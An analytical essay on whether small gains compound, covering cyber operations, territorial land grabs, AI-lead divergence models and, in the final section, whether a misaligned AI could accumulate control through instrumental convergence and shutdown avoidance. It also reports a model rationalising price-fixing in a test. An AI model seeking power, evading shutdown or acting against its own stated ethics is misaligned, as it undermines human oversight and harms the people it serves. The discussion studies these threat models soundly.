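The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in twenty led to a concession. This suggests that hacking is a poor way to make a government change its policy. But most data theft isn't meant to win a concession. China wanted the personnel records and got them, so the low rate of concessions is only weak evidence against cyber persistence theory.

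Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher in Zürich, makes a more direct challenge in *The Subversive Trilemma*. He argues that hacking is a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a ministry. It takes few resources because it turns the victim's own systems against the victim, but it works only while it stays secret. This creates a trade-off between speed, intensity and control (over the target system and the damage), so an attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. For example, a fast operation leaves little time to learn how the target works, so it is more likely to fail or do too little.

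Maschmeyer tested this on five disruptive operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russia:

| Operation | Preparation | Result | Value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Systems restored within 20 hours, before the vote | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes | Negligible |
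| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data in Ukraine and many other countries | Measurable harm to Ukraine's economy |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Minor disruption | Negligible |

The hackers tried to build on the success of their first attack on the power grid. They spent an extra year preparing a second, which could in theory have done lasting damage. But they made a mistake, and the grid operator had learned from the first attack how to restore power quickly. NotPetya did far more harm than the other attacks, but Maschmeyer attributes its scale to the hackers losing control of it.

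Ukraine should have been an easy target because the hackers were among the best in the world, they had years to practise, and Russian spies had already penetrated Ukrainian institutions. The negligible results in four of the five cases are therefore fairly strong evidence that sabotage by hacking is less useful than people feared. In a review of Maschmeyer's later book, Ewbank (2025) reports that Maschmeyer finds cyber operations even more constrained than older kinds of subversion.

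However, Maschmeyer's test covers only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something. It leaves out information theft, which provides the best examples for cyber persistence theory. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) also objects that the test ignores several key factors. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) replies that hacking becomes less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That seems right, but a patient campaign doesn't have urgent goals.

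The two sides agree more than they appear to. In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government, overthrowing it and gradually eroding its strength. He finds that hacking can carry out only the third, which is roughly what cyber persistence theorists say it does. The two sides still disagree about whether attackers can wear a country down faster than it recovers.

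### Access wears out

Unlike captured land, which an opponent usually has to fight to retake, access to a computer network can disappear because software companies fix flaws, victims find intruders or organisations replace old equipment. Using access also tends to end it, since a blackout alerts the victim to the intrusion.

Suppose an intruder, whether a spy agency or an AI model, gains 10 new footholds a month and loses 20 per cent of those it already has. It holds 10 after one month, 18 after two and about 47 after a year. The number levels off at 50, where the 20 per cent monthly loss equals the 10 new footholds. An intruder that doubles its effort and gains 20 a month levels off at 100. If it stops adding footholds, it loses half of them in about three months.

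Growth can continue only if existing footholds lead to new ones. The table shows what happens if the intruder still gains 10 a month by its own efforts, and each foothold also produces some more:

| New footholds per existing one, each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 240 | 600 | None |
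| 0.25 | 159 | 445 | 3,536 | None |

The ceiling disappears when existing footholds produce new ones as fast as the intruder loses old ones. At exactly that rate, the stock grows by 10 footholds a month. Above it, the gains compound, and in the last row the stock eventually grows by 5 per cent a month.

Even that growth can't continue forever, because the intruder runs out of targets and a large campaign attracts attention. If every 100 footholds raise the monthly loss rate by another 10 percentage points, growth in the last row stops at about 128 footholds. One repair may also remove most of the footholds at once if they depend on the same flaw.

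Defenders seem to have become much faster at finding intruders. In the cases the security company Mandiant investigated, the median time before discovery fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. This is partly because more intruders now reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. The figures also leave out intruders that nobody has found.

A few durable footholds in computer networks may be worth more than many short-lived ones. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for China had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. If every foothold had a 20 per cent chance of being lost each month, only about one in 650,000 would last that long, so some must be much safer than others. If hackers gain 10 footholds a month, and one of them is so well hidden that its monthly risk is only 1 per cent, the hidden footholds can eventually reach 100,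 while the ordinary ones level off at 45.

A hidden foothold doesn't create more footholds while it sits unused, though. If the intruder is saving it for a war, it is a weapon that may work once. Footholds in telephone companies are more worrying, because those companies carry other organisations' traffic and one foothold may lead to others. In August 2025 the FBI said that a separate Chinese campaign against telecommunications had affected more than 80 countries. That figure doesn't show how many of the intruders' footholds came from earlier ones.

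### How often small land grabs last

*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) counts 112 land grabs from 1918 to 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a state gave up territory under threat. The aggressor usually takes the land first, but bargaining models such as Fearon's still help explain why the victim doesn't fight back.

Small land grabs rarely lead directly to war when the land is an island. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, lists 36 island grabs since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 started a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. Grabs elsewhere can be more dangerous. Nuclear powers had fought each other twice by 2018, China against the Soviet Union in 1969 and Pakistan against India in 1999, both times over pieces of border land.

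An aggressor can seize land without starting a war and still lose it. Victims immediately try to reverse about two-thirds of land grabs, and most of those attempts succeed, so victims reverse more than a third of all grabs. An aggressor that expected an easy gain often gives it up when keeping it turns out to be harder than expected.

Seizing territory and keeping it doesn't seem to help a state much in seizing more. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the material value of the land can't explain most seizures since 1945. States more often take territory to be seen taking it, often because of officers' career incentives. A barren island taken to impress people at home has little cumulativity, in Van Evera's sense, because its new owner can't use it to take anything else.

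States often seek more territory when they get the chance. In 21 conflicts between states after the Second World War, they had ten opportunities to expand their territorial aims and used seven. But an opportunity may arise because the enemy is weak, not because of an earlier gain.

Altman's 2026 book extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* (2026), small seizures have persisted since 1945 while large conquests have declined, and miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars. If small seizures usually compounded, we would expect more of them to have grown into large conquests. Nuclear weapons and American alliances may have kept some from growing, so the pattern might be different without them.

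### Artificial islands in the South China Sea

Between 2013 and 2016, China built about 3,200 acres (13 square kilometres) of new land on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim. It had occupied all seven since the 1980s or 1990s, so it didn't have to remove anybody. Three of the new islands have runways long enough for bombers.

Other countries could object to the work, but they had no easy way to undo it. China ignored a July 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that rejected much of its claim to the sea. In January 2017, Rex Tillerson, soon to be US secretary of state, said China would have to stop building and lose access to the islands. The United States never tried to block that access, which would have required it to take the first military step. Altman uses Tillerson's statement to illustrate the danger of relying too heavily on threats.

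The islands, themselves a gray-zone gain, have made some later gains easier. They are roughly 1,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, and their harbours let coast guard and militia ships stay near other countries' outposts for much longer. In Boulding's terms, China now loses less strength with distance.

But the islands also provoked a response. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases, bringing the total to nine. Vietnam began building on its own reefs, and by March 2025 it had created about 70 per cent as much land in the Spratlys as China, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington. China's share of the two countries' combined total fell from well over 90 per cent in 2016 to about 59 per cent, even though China lost no land.

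China kept pressing its claims in 2025. In August, one of its warships hit one of its own coast guard vessels as they chased a Philippine patrol boat near Scarborough Shoal, which China had controlled since 2012. A month later, China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve. The Philippines still had marines on a rusting ship at Second Thomas Shoal, and through 2025 China had not taken any island or reef that another country occupied. China's patrols have grown a great deal, but its territory in the Spratlys hasn't grown much beyond the reefs it held in the 1990s.

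### Stolen designs

Harknett and Smeets, in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, use Chinese operations to argue that a hacking campaign can change the sources of a country's power. The campaigns were large. In 2013 Mandiant reported that one Chinese group had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006, and had kept its access for an average of 356 days. At the 20 per cent monthly loss rate used above, access would last only about five months on average.

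China's gains are much harder to measure. Chinese companies also hired foreign experts, bought foreign firms and spent heavily on research, so we can't tell how much of their progress came from theft. The thefts also led China and the United States to agree in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial benefit. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

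East Germany's gains from spying can be measured better because its spies' records survived. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared the information its agents sent home between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in each industry. They estimated that without the spying, East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so thousands of minor thefts added little.

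Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. This suggests that stolen knowledge can compound to some extent, because an industry that has learned more can make better use of the next secret. But as an industry catches up, it has less left to copy, and a country that only copies can't get ahead. East Germany collapsed despite its gains from spying.

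Stolen money is easier to reinvest than stolen designs. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the research company Chainalysis put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts for the year at about $2 billion. The government can spend this money on weapons or more hackers. But about three quarters of the year's total came from the Bybit theft alone.

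### Ukraine from 2014 to 2022

In early 2014 Russia used unmarked troops and local allies to take Crimea, then held a referendum there before Ukraine could react. The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. Russia tried similar tactics in the eastern region of Donbas. Some people there resisted, which gave the Ukrainian government time to send in forces, and Russia gained only part of the region.

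Maschmeyer finds no evidence that hacking contributed to either gain. Russia used hacking separately, along with propaganda and economic pressure, in a slow campaign to weaken the rest of Ukraine and keep it from moving closer to the West. He concludes that by 2021 Russia had gained territory but had not achieved its main political goals. Ukraine had signed the European Union agreement that Russia wanted to prevent.

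Russia may even have lost some influence over Ukraine by taking land. In Ukraine's 2010 presidential election, Viktor Yanukovych, the candidate friendlier to Russia, won about 78 per cent of the vote in Crimea and 90 per cent in the Donetsk region, but beat his opponent by only 3.5 points nationally. By seizing Crimea and part of Donbas, Russia removed many of its most sympathetic voters from Ukrainian elections. The fighting also turned many other Ukrainians against Russia.

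Crimea became more useful when Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022. Troops from the peninsula captured the city of Kherson within about a week, one of Russia's fastest advances, so the first gain made a later one easier militarily. But by invading, Russia stopped trying to stay below the level of war, which suggests that its leaders didn't expect the slower methods to bring Ukraine back under their influence.

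Ukraine had used the eight years to prepare. In March 2014, its acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 soldiers were ready for combat. By early 2022, the country had roughly 200,000 troops on active duty. Ukrainian forces stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv, and in November 2022 they retook Kherson.

A review in War on the Rocks judged that the war in Ukraine had not so far disproved cyber persistence theory, which predicts that most hacking will stay well below the violence of armed conflict. The theory fits the war in that respect, but it also depends on small operations adding up to a strategic gain, and Russia's biggest lasting gain from 2014 was Crimea, which it took with soldiers. *Legitimate land grabs* (Richardson, 2025) reports that Russia still held Crimea in August 2025, when President Trump told President Zelensky that Ukraine would not get it back.

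## Would a lead in AI widen or close?

The companies and countries that lead in AI have to stay ahead of rivals who copy them. Some people expect that if AI improves gradually, these rivals will stay close enough to prevent anyone from dominating. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance of a single AI project becoming able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if progress is gradual.

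### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power with a 30-year technological lead in the industrial era could have conquered everyone else, because weapons went out of date so quickly. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

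In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public ideas plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. Secrets can last long enough to matter. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy would leak much more than an AI company.

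He later withdrew a key step in the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, nearly all from public research. The leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold everywhere, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

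If progress becomes ten times faster, each year of lead is worth ten times as many ideas, but the lead also shrinks to a tenth of its length, so the leader is exactly as many ideas ahead as before. The original argument depended on the assumption that a three-year lead in today's world would still last three years in a much faster one.

If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Public research shortens the gap in time, like a strong wind pushing both cars. He still thinks a lead could become decisive if one company did a large share of the relevant research itself, perhaps 30 per cent at the start of a transition lasting several years.

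### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also dominate by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson gives two arguments that this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Both are about the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do practically all the work people do.

The first argument is that AGI would let a country turn output into more workers. More workers would produce more output, so the growth rate would rise as the economy grew. In Davidson's formula, growth rises with the square of the economy's size (the n = 2 case of the growth rule), so the largest economy pulls away. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

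Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so a leader has to be larger than all its potential opponents combined to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading without it. But a bloc that started with 55 per cent of world output would have 76 per cent once its economy had grown tenfold, and 96 per cent once it had grown a hundredfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Davidson also thinks the United States alone could reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain.

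Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. However, if output fell by two thirds everywhere, the leader's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. Members of a bloc that cut off trade might also worry that they would be excluded next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a national government could prevent such a split.

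He takes diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to followers, more seriously. China and Japan grew rapidly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that other countries had developed. AI may be easy to copy too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a single graph of the results made it easier for others to build similar systems. And when a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own systems on its answers.

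Competition between the leader's own companies would make diffusion hard to stop. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, for example, a German factory build robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely to happen through an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

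Davidson's second argument is that a leader could seize resources nobody owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country took a share of the rest in proportion to its economy, the race for space wouldn't widen anyone's lead, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output would normally lose ground once its technology reached its limits and others caught up. If it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system, other countries would still be behind after matching its technology.

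A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and robots and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson expects roughly one doubling a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion when the monopoly ended. He later decided that a company's chances were somewhat better, because AI would keep improving after AGI and could speed up the doubling.

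### How fast would ideas leak?

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less if AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. Copying should then speed up about as much as inventing, especially since a copier starts with more clues. The table shows how much this matters for a leader whose technology improves at a steady rate:

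| Leader's technology doubles every | Time needed to copy it | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 months | 12 months | 32 times |
| 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 1.4 times |

A tenfold speed-up makes the leader's advantage enormous if copying takes as long as before, but has no effect on it if copying speeds up just as much. Kokotajlo and Davidson therefore disagree mainly about whether followers will have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo expects they mostly won't until it is too late, partly because the leader could use its AI to slow them down. Davidson points out that the leader will need help from companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Those companies could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months and work with a follower instead.

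A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still not be able to control it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably develop technology that could stop its rivals from retaliating. If so, control would depend on a particular military breakthrough as well as on economic size.

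### Gaps that feed each other

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs competing after AGI. The leader can be ahead in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how widely it uses AI) and hardware (how many chips and data centres it has). Each lead fades over time as the follower catches up, but a lead in one area can add to a lead in another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI.

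When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the process:

change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − d₁ × technology gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − d₂ × deployment gap

β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much improvements in the technology increase its use. The decay rates d₁ and d₂ measure how fast the follower catches up. The model expresses gaps as logarithms, so a twofold lead counts as the same gap at any absolute level.

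A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/d₂, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of (β/d₁) × (ρ/d₂). If that is more than the original 1, the lead grows. Without any technology that improves itself, the condition for divergence is therefore

β × ρ > d₁ × d₂

Suppose the leader starts 20 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, and both gaps fade at 20 per cent a year. If capital also adjusts quickly, the ratio of the two blocs' incomes is the technology ratio times the deployment ratio, which is 1.44 at the start:

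| β and ρ | β × ρ | d₁ × d₂ | Income ratio after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 each | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.7 | 14.8 |

Both leaders start with the same advantage, but after 20 years one has almost lost it and the other is nearly 15 times as rich as its rival. Neither feedback in the second row would sustain the lead by itself.

A shortage of chips can reverse the outcome in the second case. The leader can then use more AI only by building more hardware, so its lead depends on how much of its extra income it reinvests. If the hardware gap also fades at 20 per cent a year, the reinvestment rate must exceed 0.08 for the lead to keep growing. Sytsma considers rates from 0.003 to 0.1 and compares the top of this range to spending 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure every year, a wartime level of effort.

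The model also allows for technology that improves itself, as when better AI does better AI research. The technology gap then adds to its own growth instead of fading, so any lead eventually widens.

The equations set no upper limit on the gap, so a diverging lead grows forever. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would instead settle at a very large but finite size. That would be saturation, but it might make little practical difference to a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income.

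### How much depends on the assumptions

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader started 3 to 24 months ahead. The blocs converged in about 20 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the blocs diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

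Longer head starts barely changed how often the blocs converged, but they made hundredfold gaps more common. With fast-adjusting capital, a 3-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 per cent. This matches the two-row example, where the feedbacks determine whether the lead widens or closes, and its initial size affects only by how much.

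Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 per cent of the runs that produced a hundredfold gap. But Sytsma drew the strength of this feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had self-reinforcing technology to begin with. These figures imply that a hundredfold gap emerged in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with it and 5 per cent of those without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance, but accepted the rest of the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time instead of half the time. The simulations are much more useful for showing what drives divergence than for estimating how likely it is.

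Sytsma bases the top of the range on a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. As Sytsma summarises it, AI software has recently been improving as if the available computing power doubled every six months, and automating the research could make this three to six times faster. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. This gives about 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. The calculation only weakly supports this number, because it estimates how fast the leader would pull away, while the model requires an estimate of how much that speed increases as the lead grows.

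Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The strongest response combined slowing the leader's research with limiting its access to chips and its ability to reinvest. This averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and in 92.8 per cent of the others. Acting earlier raised the 11.5 per cent to about 25 per cent. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, so self-reinforcing technology would also leave followers less time to respond.

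The success rate is low partly because of how the test is set up. Even the strongest response lowers the technology feedback by only 0.06, so it can make the feedback negative only if the feedback started below 0.06. A follower that could lower it further would presumably succeed more often.

The largest omission is other countries. With only two blocs, no third country can join an alliance against the leader, sell chips to the follower or share research with it. Davidson's argument about trade suggests that other countries could decide the outcome, since a leader with less than half of world output can lose to a united opposition. But European history shows that such an opposition may form late or not at all.

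### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence is whether AI now speeds up its own development, because self-reinforcing technology matters so much in these models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

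OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that the company's AI agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents' abilities were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

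These figures don't show how much faster research as a whole has become. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that its 3.1 figure measures how long the agents run, not how much faster OpenAI makes discoveries. If agents did half the work ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole job would be 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

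Outside researchers have had trouble measuring the effect too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help show whether the feedback is getting stronger.

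Even a large speed-up wouldn't necessarily widen a lead. If all developers can buy equally good AI, they all speed up together. The leader benefits more only if it uses better AI than its rivals can get, or gets more out of the same AI.

Returns to research also matter. Suppose AI does all the research, and software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of the total research done so far. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so the total follows the earlier growth rule, with r in place of n. Imagine a leader that has done 11 per cent more research than its follower, and that neither learns from the other. By the time the leader's total has grown a hundredfold, its advantage has changed as follows:

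| Returns to research (r) | Leader's total research relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.04 times |
| 1 | 1.11 times |
| 1.2 | 1.30 times |
| 2 | 12 times |

Returns just above 1 can therefore produce very rapid progress without giving a slightly better developer much advantage. Modest diffusion could easily cancel the gain at r = 1.2. The calculation also leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as researchers, so a chip shortage could slow the leader.

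### Leads between companies

Leads between AI companies have so far been short. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests, and finds that the top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024. But the companies sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 change came mostly from OpenAI, which overtook the others. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, and the company has since passed OpenAI.

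OpenAI's lead evidently didn't compound enough to keep Anthropic behind. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach models to reason, and that Anthropic adopted it later, which would be diffusion. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, which would be closer to self-reinforcing technology. If they are right, Anthropic's lead should be harder to close than OpenAI's was, but that lead is too recent to tell.

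Companies do hoard ideas, as Kokotajlo expected. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. But companies sometimes share information that could help their rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki said this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he considered it worthwhile because companies could use the measure to agree on limits to AI progress.

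Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't capture the later stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore match its rivals on pretraining loss and still be well ahead in practice.

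This later training seems to account for a lot of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that capabilities rose about half as fast among models with the same pretraining loss as among the best open-weight models overall (the plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models are similar, an agreed limit on pretraining loss would slow the leaders but leave them considerable room to pull further ahead.

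### The United States and China

The gap between American and Chinese models is also fairly small. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put the best American systems at least several months ahead, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese companies and wants stricter controls on chip exports to China.

The gap in hardware is far larger and seems to be growing. An analysis cited by Anthropic projected that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Chinese developers can use more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also obtain American chips.

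Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. But a large advantage in chips has so far produced only a small advantage in models. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers' talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Davidson expected copying of the kind seen in distillation when companies sell access to their AI.

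The value of extra chips also depends on how much progress comes from ideas. In May, Anthropic said most past gains in AI had come from using more computing power. In December, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still thought computing power might be the most important resource for research. A rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a chip factory, so algorithmic progress should be harder to keep to oneself. But if new algorithms come mainly from experiments that need enormous numbers of chips, the leader will keep finding them first.

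A follower with nearly equal models could also fall behind in using them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, but this did little to close the gap in data centres. In Sytsma's model, a large enough hardware gap can keep a lead growing even when the technology spreads fairly freely. Anthropic said in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed models from the leading developers. It also said Chinese companies had begun to keep their best models private, which would make it harder for others to learn from them.

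## Could a misaligned AI build control out of small gains?

In a race between developers, each developer is supposed to control its own systems. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would itself be a competitor. It might start with access only to the computers it runs on, so it would probably have to build any control from many smaller gains.

The usual reason for worry is an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argued that some things, such as resources, information and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. To get from there to control, the argument needs five premises:

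1. More resources and influence would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.
2. A capable system would therefore try to get them.
3. Each gain would help it make further gains.
4. The gains would last.
5. People would fail to stop it in time.

Premises 3 to 5 are the general requirements for small gains to add up to control. Premises 1 and 2 only give the AI a motive, which doesn't affect returns, just as finding money useful doesn't make most people rich.

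### How strong is the motive?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even the motive to seek power is weaker than it looks. A person can have many uses for money and still not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the rule of law. To threaten everyone, an AI would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. A slightly misaligned system, such as Thorstad's example of one that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea, needn't want power that much.

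Thorstad also doubts that training would produce such extreme goals by accident. Many examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and began collecting keys for their own sake. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system that gives the right answer doesn't always act on it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had described price-fixing as unethical.

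*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes instrumental convergence. It models an agent that moves between a fixed number of states, each with some reward, and always acts to earn the most reward. The agent's power in a given state is how much reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If it maximizes only its long-run average reward, it settles in the state with the highest reward. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping that reward with another state's makes the other state best instead. If the four rewards are all different, shutdown is best in a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states. With 99 other states, it is best in one out of a hundred.

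Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. If one choice offers a copy of everything that a second choice offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the first as favour the second. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended the results to some agents that behave suboptimally and to agents that learn their own goals.

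An AI that can avoid being switched off is still far from taking control, though. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else. Their theorems compare how many options each choice leaves open. They don't cover whether further gains get easier or harder, or how opponents respond, so they can't show whether an advantage would compound.

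Counting arrangements is also a doubtful guide to the goals of real systems, because designers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad illustrates this with an imaginary Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where an agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland replaced the single shutdown state, the same theorems would imply that most agents tend to go there, and the danger would be easy to avoid. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the argument that it would resist shutdown fails too.

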